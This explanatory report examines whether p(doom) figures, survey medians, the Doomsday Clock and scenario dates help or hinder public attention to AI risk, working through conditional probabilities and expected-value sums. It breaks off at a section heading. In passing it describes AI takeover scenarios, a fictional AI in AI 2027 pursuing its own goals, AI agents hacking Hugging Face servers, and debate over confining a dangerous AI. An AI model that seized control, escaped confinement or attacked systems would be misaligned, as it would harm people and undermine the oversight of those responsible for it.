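# Do simple, memorable numbers help or hinder public attention to AI risk?

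## What the headline numbers are

People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe often put the warning into a number. The best known is p(doom), or "probability of doom", which is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. One researcher's p(doom) may be 5% and a colleague's 50%, and the two may have different events and deadlines in mind. In this report, a "headline number" is any short figure that someone uses to convey AI risk to the public, including a survey result, a clock face, a calendar year or a rising line on a chart. Defenders of such figures think they make people take the danger seriously, while critics think they are vague and misleading.

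Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, research on whether AI systems will act as people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 he wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he added that researchers had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and were not clearly on track to find one. The lack of a plan is arguably more informative than the number, but the Los Angeles Times put the number in its headline, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A short number can get public attention that a long argument perhaps would not.

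A number like 10% is quick to grasp, and even a listener who cannot follow a dispute about training methods can compare it with other risks. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) immediately makes such a comparison, saying that almost nobody would accept those odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. A number also commits the speaker to a more specific claim. Saying "over 10%" rules out one in a thousand, while "I am worried" can mean almost any level of worry.

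The reasons behind a headline number are the first thing to be lost. Scripps News remarked in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the numbers sounded precise, then asked how exactly software would kill 8.3 billion people. The prediction offers few details on that. The speaker's uncertainty is lost too. Axios explained that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear a safety alarm. Even the deadline can change. The Los Angeles Times gave Hubinger's ten years correctly in its article, but the summary above it said "this decade", which leaves little more than three years.

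### Five kinds of number

Headline numbers are produced in different ways. Hubinger's is a personal probability, meaning his own degree of belief based on what he knows, and no outside procedure determines it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, has given an estimate of 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) printed that remark beside his estimate.

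*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported on a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from the autumn of 2023. One question asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median, or middle, of the 1,321 answers was 5%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Other headline percentages are shares of respondents. In the same survey, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Fortune (2023) reported that 36% of researchers in a Stanford University survey thought AI decisions could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe". A hurried reader can easily mistake these shares for the probability of a catastrophe.

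The Doomsday Clock is the standard example of a symbolic clock. Since 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, an American magazine, has used the clock's time left before midnight to show how close the world is to catastrophe. The minutes don't correspond to fixed probabilities, and the people who set the clock consider nuclear war and climate change as well as AI.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is a scenario that gives dates to events in the development of AI. Grey and Segerie (2025) summarise the plot in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. In March 2027 a fictional company called OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than the best humans. By summer the company is running hundreds of thousands of AIs as researchers. Then its latest system shows signs of pursuing its own goals, and the company's leaders must choose between shutting it down and continuing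 to race. The headline number is the year in the title, which is given without a probability. The columnist Ross Douthat, introducing Kokotajlo to his audience, said that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us".

A measured trend records what has already happened. The best AI score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects, was 44% when forecasters made predictions about it in 2021. Grey and Segerie report that it rose to 67.5% in 2022 and 86.4% in 2023. Anyone can check such figures, which is an advantage over a personal probability. But test scores measure ability, so readers have to work out for themselves what they imply about danger.

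### From a forum comment to the newspapers

Nobody is certain who first wrote "p(doom)", but the usual candidate is Tim Tyler, a programmer who used it on 25 May 2009 in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the future of AI. The Canadian newspaper L'Express also gives the 2009 date and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early voice on AI risk, with making it popular. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes it as an inside joke from the same period.

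Tyler used the term to ask why people had so consistently overestimated the probability of doom, not to warn anyone. One explanation he offered was attention-seeking, and his example was the astronomer Martin Rees, who got attention by printing a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*. In the same exchange he mocked the Doomsday Clock, which by his reckoning had stood at about five minutes to midnight for over fifty years. If the term is correctly attributed to Tyler, the complaint that doom numbers are marketing is as old as the term.

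Others on the early forums used the numbers to decide what to work on. Yudkowsky, arguing online with the novelist Greg Egan, put the odds that badly made AI would wipe out humanity at easily more than 10%. He added that a good argument for a figure under 1% would be reason to turn to other neglected dangers. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, answered a similar question in 2011 with "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said he did not think anybody had a good estimate. These exchanges were between insiders, where such loose answers did little harm.

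Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, brought such estimates to general readers in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6 from all causes, and at 1 in 10 from AI whose goals do not match those of its makers. Both figures are his own judgements, but readers know what they refer to because he gives a time period and a strict definition. He counts a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe, but not a disaster that kills most people if the survivors eventually rebuild.

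The press took up the subject in earnest after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The following spring, hundreds of people, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That July, ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) reported to Australian readers that AI experts had been asking one another "What's your p(doom)?" According to *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025), asking the question became almost common even outside Silicon Valley, and Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was among those with an answer (about 15%).

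### The public lists

Once well-known people had p(doom) figures, others began to collect them. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, ranks the names alongside familiar dangers in its *List of p(doom) values*. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, appear between a gunshot wound to the chest and one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. Weekly BASE jumping for a year is further down, and the yearly risk of a shark attack is at the bottom. The more sober *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts people by whether they think outside controls on AI can be enough, and marks those who build or fund AI systems.

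By the autumn of 2026, the longest list of these estimates had about forty names. The investor Marc Andreessen gives 0%. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, gives less than 0.01%, which he considers less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, gives 10–25%, Bengio 20%, the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving 50% and Kokotajlo 70–80%. Yudkowsky gives more than 95%, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, gives 99.9% or more, roughly ten thousand times LeCun's figure.

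The entries vary in precision and in who gave them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind say only "more than zero", while Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gives a range of 10% to 90%. Hinton has two figures, over 50% as his own impression and 10–20% once he allows for other people's opinions. The list also includes two technology journalists and a live streamer. Not all of these people mean the same thing by "doom". PauseAI acknowledges this ambiguity on its own page, and *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) argues that it is bad enough to retire the term.

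### Some terms from probability

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes something, as in "I'm 80% sure I locked the door". *What is "p(doom)"?* explains that a p(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom has occurred in 20% of some set of past cases. A frequency, by contrast, comes from counting. Cosmos Institute gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. A subjective probability may rest on good reasons, but it can't be looked up in a set of records.

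A conditional probability is the chance of one thing on the assumption that another happens: the chance of missing the train if the bus is late. Many alarming figures are of this type. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put human extinction at 70% within three years, provided that there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. To get from there to an overall probability a listener needs two more numbers. With C for the condition, the rule is

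P(doom) = P(C) × P(doom if C) + P(not C) × P(doom if not C).

Suppose a listener accepts the 70% figure, gives the condition a 40% chance, and thinks the risk would otherwise be 5%. The listener's overall estimate is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 31%. If a headline leaves out the condition, the 70% it reports is more than twice that estimate.

Bengio used the same arithmetic to reach his 20% estimate. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI or its users would then turn it against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives at least 25%, so he must have considered something else that lowered the total.

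The mean and the median are both averages, but they can differ widely. If five colleagues take 10, 10, 15, 20 and 120 minutes to get to work, the median (the middle value) is 15 minutes, but the one long journey raises the mean (the total divided by five) to 35. Similarly, the researchers' median answer on extinction was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%, according to Kauk. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean of 14.4% that often appears in the press comes from another version of the question, with a limit of 100 years. A journalist can therefore correctly report 5%, 14% or 16% from the same survey.

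Averages also hide disagreement. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the models probably reflect published polls and other human writing. People who ask a chatbot may therefore wrongly conclude that experts agree.

Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. More modest AI forecasts can be checked against outcomes. In 2021, forecasters predicted the best AI score a year later on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Grey and Segerie give the result as 50.3%. Judging a forecaster's calibration takes many predictions,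 so one miss does not settle it. Extinction forecasts cannot be checked this way because there can be no series of cases to score.

### What "help" could mean

Headline numbers could help or hinder at least four outcomes: whether people notice and discuss AI risk (attention), worry about it (concern), rank it above other worries (priority), and do anything about it, such as voting, giving money or passing a law (action).

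Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. The resignation post that Hubinger was backing in September 2026 drew over 110 million views, by Axios's count. That is a lot of attention, but a view only means that the post appeared on someone's screen, and people also share what they find ridiculous. Attention can also reduce concern. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) numbers "a bit like baseball cards" and forget that even a 5% chance of killing everyone should cause extreme alarm.

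Worry also doesn't determine which issues people put first. Axios noted that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers before extinction became part of the debate, and a voter who fears both may still vote based on power bills. Action is even harder to trace to a number. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, but crediting any p(doom) for that would require knowing what he would have done without it. Legislators can also act on expert advice while most voters are focused on other issues, so the four outcomes need not happen in order. If an experiment finds that readers worry more five minutes after seeing "10%", that is evidence about concern, but it doesn't show whether any of them would support a law a year later.

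## Why advocates put a number on the risk

People who state a p(doom) in public mostly want to draw attention to AI risk, and some also want governments to give it higher priority. They make several separate arguments for using a number, some stronger than others.

The simplest argument for using a number is that it is short enough to repeat. Xataka's *Están jugando con nuestras vidas*, a Spanish news report from September 2026, opens by saying that the number "more than 10%" had gone viral, and only then names Hubinger. The details attached to the number are repeated less accurately. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's post with its ten-year deadline, then a few lines later gave the deadline as 2030. In December L'Express credited the 10% to Jacob Coxon, the colleague whose resignation Hubinger had been backing. Shendruk and Xataka were also writing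 to dismiss the figure, and they had to repeat it to do so.

Numbers also let a listener compare speakers. LeCun and Yampolskiy could both say they had thought hard about the dangers of AI, and a listener wouldn't know that their estimates differ ten-thousandfold. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a post on an online forum, recommends asking people who build AI at the leading companies for their p(doom). If the answer is below 1%, the writer assumes that the person probably doesn't know the arguments, and sometimes explains them. If it is 80%, the two of them can skip the explanation and discuss what someone in that job should do.

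Even very rough answers can be useful. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball debated AI, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. That gap largely explains why they favour different policies, and it would have done so almost as well if Tegmark had said 80%. LeCun has heard the arguments for years and rejects them, so a low answer is not always a sign of ignorance. Comparing answers also doesn't show who is right. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites a survey in which the middle half of researchers' answers ran from 1% to 25%, and asks what a non-expert should do with that range.

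A newcomer mainly learns from a p(doom) how worried other people are. *In partial defence of p(doom)* points out that most people have never encountered the arguments and don't know how much alarm there is in the field. The post's example is Hinton, a founder of his field who regrets his life's work and thinks it more likely than not to kill everyone. Someone who hears this has a reason to look at the arguments, whether or not they turn out to be good. Asking for a figure can also reveal worries that insiders don't volunteer, since a researcher who expects the worst may be cheerful enough that her friends take her for an optimist.

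Defenders also say that a number is harder to water down than a phrase like "serious concerns". An AI researcher may call the risk "high", but a climate scientist may say the same of floods. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) thinks lab researchers' percentages mislead the public, because people assume that an expert's probability comes from some well-understood procedure. But he also makes a rather good case for such numbers, because he looked for substitutes and found none that he liked. The phrase "a small but serious chance" leaves out the estimate. A full explanation (there are no good models, researchers disagree, but if forced I would say 20%) is accurate but rarely quoted in full. A survey median is correct but is not the speaker's own view. Declining to give a number, while calling the risk far too high, conveys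 hardly anything.

Advocates' remaining claim is that giving a number commits the speaker. The economist Tim Harford wrote in the Financial Times in September 2026 that the psychologist Philip Tetlock came to study forecasts after noticing that many experts were too vague for anybody to hold them to account. A warning that Ruritania "may soon be facing a currency crisis", for example, doesn't define a crisis or say how soon it might happen. Tetlock's remedy was to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Hubinger did set a deadline, but waiting is of little use for testing a forecast of everyone's death. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, defends giving probabilities for such one-off events, and treats the end of humanity the same way as an election or a Mars landing.

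In practice, people who state or accept a p(doom) commit themselves more to acting on it than to a testable forecast. A researcher who says 10% can expect someone to ask why he still works at an AI company. A listener who believes him also has to consider what to do about the risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gowers admits that he used to avoid the subject because he feared the moral responsibilities it might bring. He asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. He eventually read up on the subject, but others in his position may keep avoiding it.

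Some of the strongest critics accept that the numbers get attention. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no validated method produces them. Yet in its introduction from autumn 2026, they grant that talk of p(doom) is driving public discussion and policy attention "to an unprecedented degree". They are close observers reporting an impression, without measurements, but they have no motive to promote p(doom).

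### From a probability to a priority

The argument that society should put AI risk ahead of other problems depends on a multiplication. Gowers gives a short version of it. In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He then set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and Gowers agreed to join its advisory panel although he was less worried than Tsimerman. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, Gowers writes, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the sum is

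expected lives saved = cut in probability × people alive = 0.001 × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million.

"Expected" means an average over the possible outcomes. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the mathematicians' work makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and in the remaining case it saves everybody. The 0.1% has to mean 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it meant a thousandth of a 10% risk, the work would save only 830,000 expected lives.

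The formula does not include the starting level of risk. A fall from 50% to 49.9% saves as many expected lives as a fall from 10% to 9.9%, so two people with very different p(doom) figures can agree on what the mathematicians' work is worth. They will disagree if they expect a measure to remove a fixed share of the risk, since a treaty that halves the danger saves five times as many expected lives if the risk starts at 50% than if it starts at 10%.

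| Starting risk | Expected lives saved by a cut of 0.1 points | Expected lives saved by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | not possible | 415,000 |
| 1% | 8.3 million | 41.5 million |
| 10% | 8.3 million | 415 million |
| 50% | 8.3 million | about 2.1 billion |

The level of risk matters most in the top row. Someone who agrees with LeCun that the risk is below 0.01% cannot think that anybody will cut it by 0.1 percentage points, because the whole risk is smaller than that. From 1% upwards, halving the risk saves tens of millions of expected lives or more, and the case for a serious effort no longer depends much on the exact figure.

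For that reason some people who work on AI risk see little value in a precise p(doom). They argue on forums that any figure over about 1% is enough to show which measures are worth taking, and that they would fund the same safety projects at 1%, 10% or 99%. A reader commenting on Hanania's article argues that governments should adopt very similar policies for a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction, because in either case the aim is to make the risk many times smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust all these estimates, agree that a 10% risk over a few decades would make AI a top priority if the figure were sound. If a rough threshold is enough, choosing between Bengio's 20% and Amodei's 10–25% matters far less than knowing whether the risk is nearer 1% or 0.01%.

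The arithmetic also requires an estimate of how much a given project would reduce the risk, which headline numbers leave out. Gowers only supposes a reduction of 0.1%, and nobody knows whether better mathematics would achieve that much. According to Gowers, Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more. A government could not decide whether to pay for the treaty or the institute from p(doom) alone, even if the estimate were perfectly accurate.

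Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that once extinction is on one side of the calculation, almost any sacrifice to prevent it looks tolerable. The formula does allow this, since even a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk comes to 8,300 expected lives saved, and such a cut is easy to claim. The article adds that the severity of an outcome tells us little about its probability, and that the argument should depend on the probability. This is a good reason to ask for evidence about both the risk and the proposed cut before multiplying, but less of a reason to ignore a risk of several percent, if there is one.

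### Does the number start a conversation or replace it?

Harford objects more to people's reasons for making forecasts than to the arithmetic. Forecasts are often small talk. Saying that Arsenal will win the Champions League starts a conversation and feels more intelligent than discussing the weather, and Harford calls this "cognitive snack food". Other forecasts are bids for attention, and he thinks AI companies have won plenty of it at the expense of other dangers. Even poor forecasts can make a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, tried to apply Newton's ideas to the economy without much success, but did well by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true.

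Harford accepts that some forecasts help people make decisions, as with traffic and weather, where there is plenty of data. But he also describes a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power while giving little thought to the form it would take. People went on to buy laptops and game consoles, a change the company could not have foreseen from even an accurate forecast of demand. Similarly, even if a 10% estimate of AI risk were correct, a government could not learn from it which systems are dangerous or what to do about them. Harford ends by asking whether "the ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to start serious conversations about AI or a good way to avoid them.

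*In partial defence of p(doom)* gives the best reply to Harford, although it was not written as one. It concedes that people mean different things by the term, that they adjust their estimates to match one another's, and that two people who already know the subject have better things to discuss. The writer would not bother to spread p(doom) as a concept, but argues that an answer to "How likely is it?" leads naturally to "Why do you think so?", and then people can discuss their reasons. Whether the first answer was well calibrated hardly matters for this purpose. The writer's own figure is about 80%, though the writer admits to being "widely uncalibrated on such things".

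Liron Shapira hosts *Doom Debates*, an online show with a regular segment called "What's Your P(Doom)?". In an October 2026 episode, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, he puts the question to his guest Zack Korman twelve minutes in. The segment takes nine minutes of a recording that lasts over two hours. They spend much of the rest discussing whether anyone can confine a dangerous AI and whether rival AIs would keep each other in check. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, an article for general readers, Singal introduces p(doom) near the top and then uses it to bring in superintelligence and the idea that an AI could kill people without malice.

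However, Shapira's audience has chosen to listen to a long debate. Singal was writing in a week when OpenAI had shelved a model over safety concerns, so he might well have discussed the same issues without p(doom). The reply to Harford works best when somebody is there to ask "why?", which is easy in conversation. Someone who sees "10%" in a headline has to read on to find the reasons, and many people don't.

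### A warning with no percentage in it

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* got attention without giving a probability or a date. The AI scientists and company heads who signed the 22-word sentence in May 2023 agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

The aims of the Center, a San Francisco non-profit, were close to those of people who defend p(doom). The preamble to its statement says that experts find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to open up discussion and publicise how many experts share that concern. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on an online forum, also expresses the hope of moving extinction risk further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people regard as respectable.

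More than 300 people had signed by the day of release, according to Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn That Minimizing ‘Risk of Extinction From AI’*. The signers included the company heads, Hinton, Bengio and the researchers who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists a former president of Estonia and professors from Chinese universities, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

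The statement got wide coverage. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) brought it to German readers, printing it in full and noting that the preamble was more than twice as long. In Australia, Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quoted the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". Complex, which mostly covers popular culture, also ran the story. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. A warning can clearly get attention without a percentage, at least when people this prominent sign it, though the same sentence from unknown students would probably have been ignored.

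Leaving out the number did not prevent distortion or suspicion. The Center's own press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". That headline compares the size of the two dangers, but the signatories had said only that both deserved priority. The Los Angeles Times asked in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

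Leaving a percentage out of the statement probably helped it attract signatures. The public estimates of Altman, Hassabis, Bengio and Hinton run from "more than zero" to over 50%. The four would probably not have agreed on a figure, but they could all call the matter a priority. However, readers could not tell from the statement whether a given signatory put the risk at 1% or 50%. A percentage may be more useful to one person explaining how worried she is than to a coalition.

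None of this shows how much attention a number adds. The 2023 statement came out two months after another open letter had called for a pause in AI development, so newspapers were already interested. Hubinger gave a number in his post, but he also wrote plainly that AI could kill all humans. Harford isn't sure why that post in particular drew attention. He wonders about the timing, soon after AI agents had hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and about the post's "maniacally cheery exclamation mark".

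The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no percentage in it either, but it expresses a conditional probability of about 100% in words that are easy to remember. In an anniversary post of the same name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report that the book was an instant bestseller and that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress. They are hardly neutral judges of its success, but a congressman holding up the book is at least the kind of attention they wanted.

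## What a single probability leaves out

Readers can see from the "if" in that title what Yudkowsky and Soares are assuming. They learn much less from "My p(doom) is 20%." In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King complains that the term can refer to the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after somebody builds a sufficiently advanced system. He reckons there are about ten more meanings. People who don't specify which one they mean can argue at length without noticing that they are answering different questions.

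### Which outcome, and by when?

Extinction is the obvious meaning of "doom", but some speakers also count a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. A comment under King's post illustrates the problem with two invented characters, Alice and Bob, who both think AI will very probably take power from humanity without killing everyone. Alice counts that as doom and gives 90%. Bob counts only extinction, so he gives 5% and says that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob expects people to stay in charge, but he puts the chance of losing control at 95% and accepts it for the sake of progress. Someone comparing their numbers could think they disagree about what will happen, when they disagree only about whether it is acceptable.

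Two people with the same p(doom) can expect very different futures. The forum post *Taboo P(doom)* describes one who expects AI to take humans apart for their atoms and another who expects a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and everyone may live very well. A measure that prevents one of these outcomes might do nothing about the other. Some people even expect AI to kill 99.999% of humanity but call their p(doom) roughly zero because they think it will keep a few thousand people alive for study.

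People who give a probability also differ over which causes to include. Axios calls "doom" a catch-all that covers people using AI to make weapons as well as systems that escape human control. One forum writer estimates the causes separately, giving a 2.6% chance that AI with the wrong goals kills or disempowers everyone, and about an 8% chance that AI brings about the same result in other ways. Gowers had to explain that he would use "x-risk" to mean only extinction caused by AI, since the term normally covers other dangers too.

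Dario Amodei's estimate has no defined outcome or date. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, while TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took him to mean "a society-ending disaster". He was probably speaking loosely, since the two percentages add up to 100 and leave no room for a merely disappointing future. Two years earlier, Fortune (2023) reported an interview in which he put the risk that "this will go wrong" at 10% or 20%. The public list that gives him 10–25% combines the two answers, though he may have become more worried in between or had a different event in mind.

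Other speakers leave the deadline open or answer a question with an unusual deadline. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50% for "an undefined time period". Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind gave about 20%, but her interviewer had asked how likely she herself was to die from AI before 2100. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes both on the same page. The deadline can make a large difference. Someone who thinks that today's language models are a dead end, but that whatever eventually replaces them will be hard to control, might give 1% by 2030 and 40% by 2100.

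Many speakers also assume that somebody will build the dangerous system. They may be thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most mental work, or of superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving's 50% applies only if someone creates superintelligence, but the longest public list prints it in the same column as everyone else's figure. King points out that people with different assumptions need to argue about different things, such as whether language models can become AGI, how quickly AGI would turn into superintelligence, and how hard that would be to align. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible and someone who thinks it will be easy to control could both say 1% for different reasons.

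### One set of beliefs, six numbers

An invented example shows how far the answers can spread. Suppose a forecaster called Nora gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years and an 80% chance by 2100. If it arrives, at whatever date, she thinks there is a 50% chance of an AI takeover, in which people permanently lose control of the world. If there is a takeover, she gives a 50% chance that everybody dies. To keep the sums simple, the harm follows at once. Her probability of extinction within ten years is then

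P(superintelligence) × P(takeover if superintelligence) × P(extinction if takeover) = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%.

Using 0.8 as the first number moves the deadline to 2100, and dropping it assumes that superintelligence arrives. Dropping the last number gives the probability of takeover instead of extinction.

| | Within ten years | By 2100 | If superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 20% | 40% | 50% |
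| Human extinction | 10% | 20% | 25% |

Nora could honestly give any of these figures as her p(doom) without changing her mind about anything. If she says 10% and a colleague with identical beliefs says 50%, a journalist might report a fivefold disagreement where there is none. The reverse can happen too. Since 20% appears twice in the table, two people who both say 20% may mean different disasters, decades apart.

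Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, published separate probabilities for several outcomes in 2023, after people misread some numbers he had given on a podcast. He put AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for AI that humans build and 7% for smarter AI that those systems build later. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 of those 20 points, and other dangers, such as more destructive wars, accounted for the remaining 9.

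Christiano's highest figure was 46%, for humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. It combines the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and another 15% for failures such as a permanent dystopia. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes both the 20% and the 46%, while the longest public list gives his figure as about 50%. One reader of his post had assumed that his figure for this outcome was nearer 20%, and discovered that their own view was closer to Christiano's than they had expected. Christiano also warned against reading too much into any of the numbers. He wrote that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next, often without having learned anything new.

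### The choices inside a forecast

Nora's 40% for superintelligence within ten years includes a guess about what governments will do. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of a treaty that successfully bans it for the decade, and a 50% chance that somebody builds it if there is no treaty. Her overall chance of superintelligence is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Her estimate of the risk of extinction from superintelligence in those ten years is zero with the treaty and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, without it. Her 10% is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks the treaty is. A minister who hears only "10%" learns nothing about the treaty, which is the part of the forecast that ministers can influence.

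A commenter on an online forum gave a more extreme pair of figures, a 0.07 probability that any human will be alive in 100 years, rising to 0.98 if all AI research stopped. The first figure amounts to a p(doom) of 93%, which sounds like despair, but the same person thinks humanity would almost certainly survive if the research stopped. The two figures are consistent only if the commenter thinks a stop is unlikely. Its probability can't be above about 7% (0.07 ÷ 0.98), because a higher chance of a stop would by itself raise the overall probability of survival past 0.07.

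Some people give a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and others because they think it can but won't. If most of them hold the second view but the public assumes they hold the first, people may give up on measures that would have worked. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls a single p(doom) "defeatist" for this reason.

Low figures can depend on human choices as well. A software engineer known as 15 puts extinction by 2100 at less than 1%, but only because 15 expects humanity will always find ways to intervene. In PauseAI's list, the estimate of the group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, has a note beside it that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". A reader commenting on Hanania's article suspects that many optimists are counting on governments to ban or curb the technology. If so, their low estimates assume government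 action and would not justify a politician's decision to leave AI unregulated.

Saying a forecast aloud can also change how likely it is to come true. One forum writer imagines telling a spouse that there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years. The spouse takes this as a lack of commitment and replies with 14%, and their estimates keep rising until they divorce. If the head of an AI company predicts that nobody will slow down, rivals may reasonably conclude that he won't either. Another forum user objects that one person's best and worst choices probably change the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points. That seems right for most people who quote a p(doom), but less so for Amodei or a head of government.

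### Allowing for other people's opinions

Geoffrey Hinton has given two figures for the risk from AI, over 50% and 10–20%. The higher figure is based on his own reasoning alone, and the lower is his best guess after taking into account that well-informed colleagues disagree. In 2024 he explained that he didn't usually give the higher one because others thought the risk was lower. He was open about the difference, but Axios reports only the lower figure and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports only the higher one.

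When someone averages experts' estimates, it matters whether the experts have already adjusted them for other people's views. A forum writer explains this with a jar of beans. One person guesses that it holds 1,000. An expert privately thinks 5,000, but cautiously writes down 3,000 after seeing the first guess. Their independent guesses would have averaged 3,000, but the written ones average 2,000, because the first guess partly counts twice. The expert's 3,000 may well be her best estimate given the other guess, so a listener who wants one person's best guess should ask for the adjusted figure. But someone collecting many estimates should ask for the unadjusted ones.

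The two can differ widely. The same forum writer cannot tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well without assuming some mysterious breakthrough, and in that sense has a p(doom) of 100%. The writer's figure is much lower after allowing for ignorance.

### Yudkowsky's substitute question

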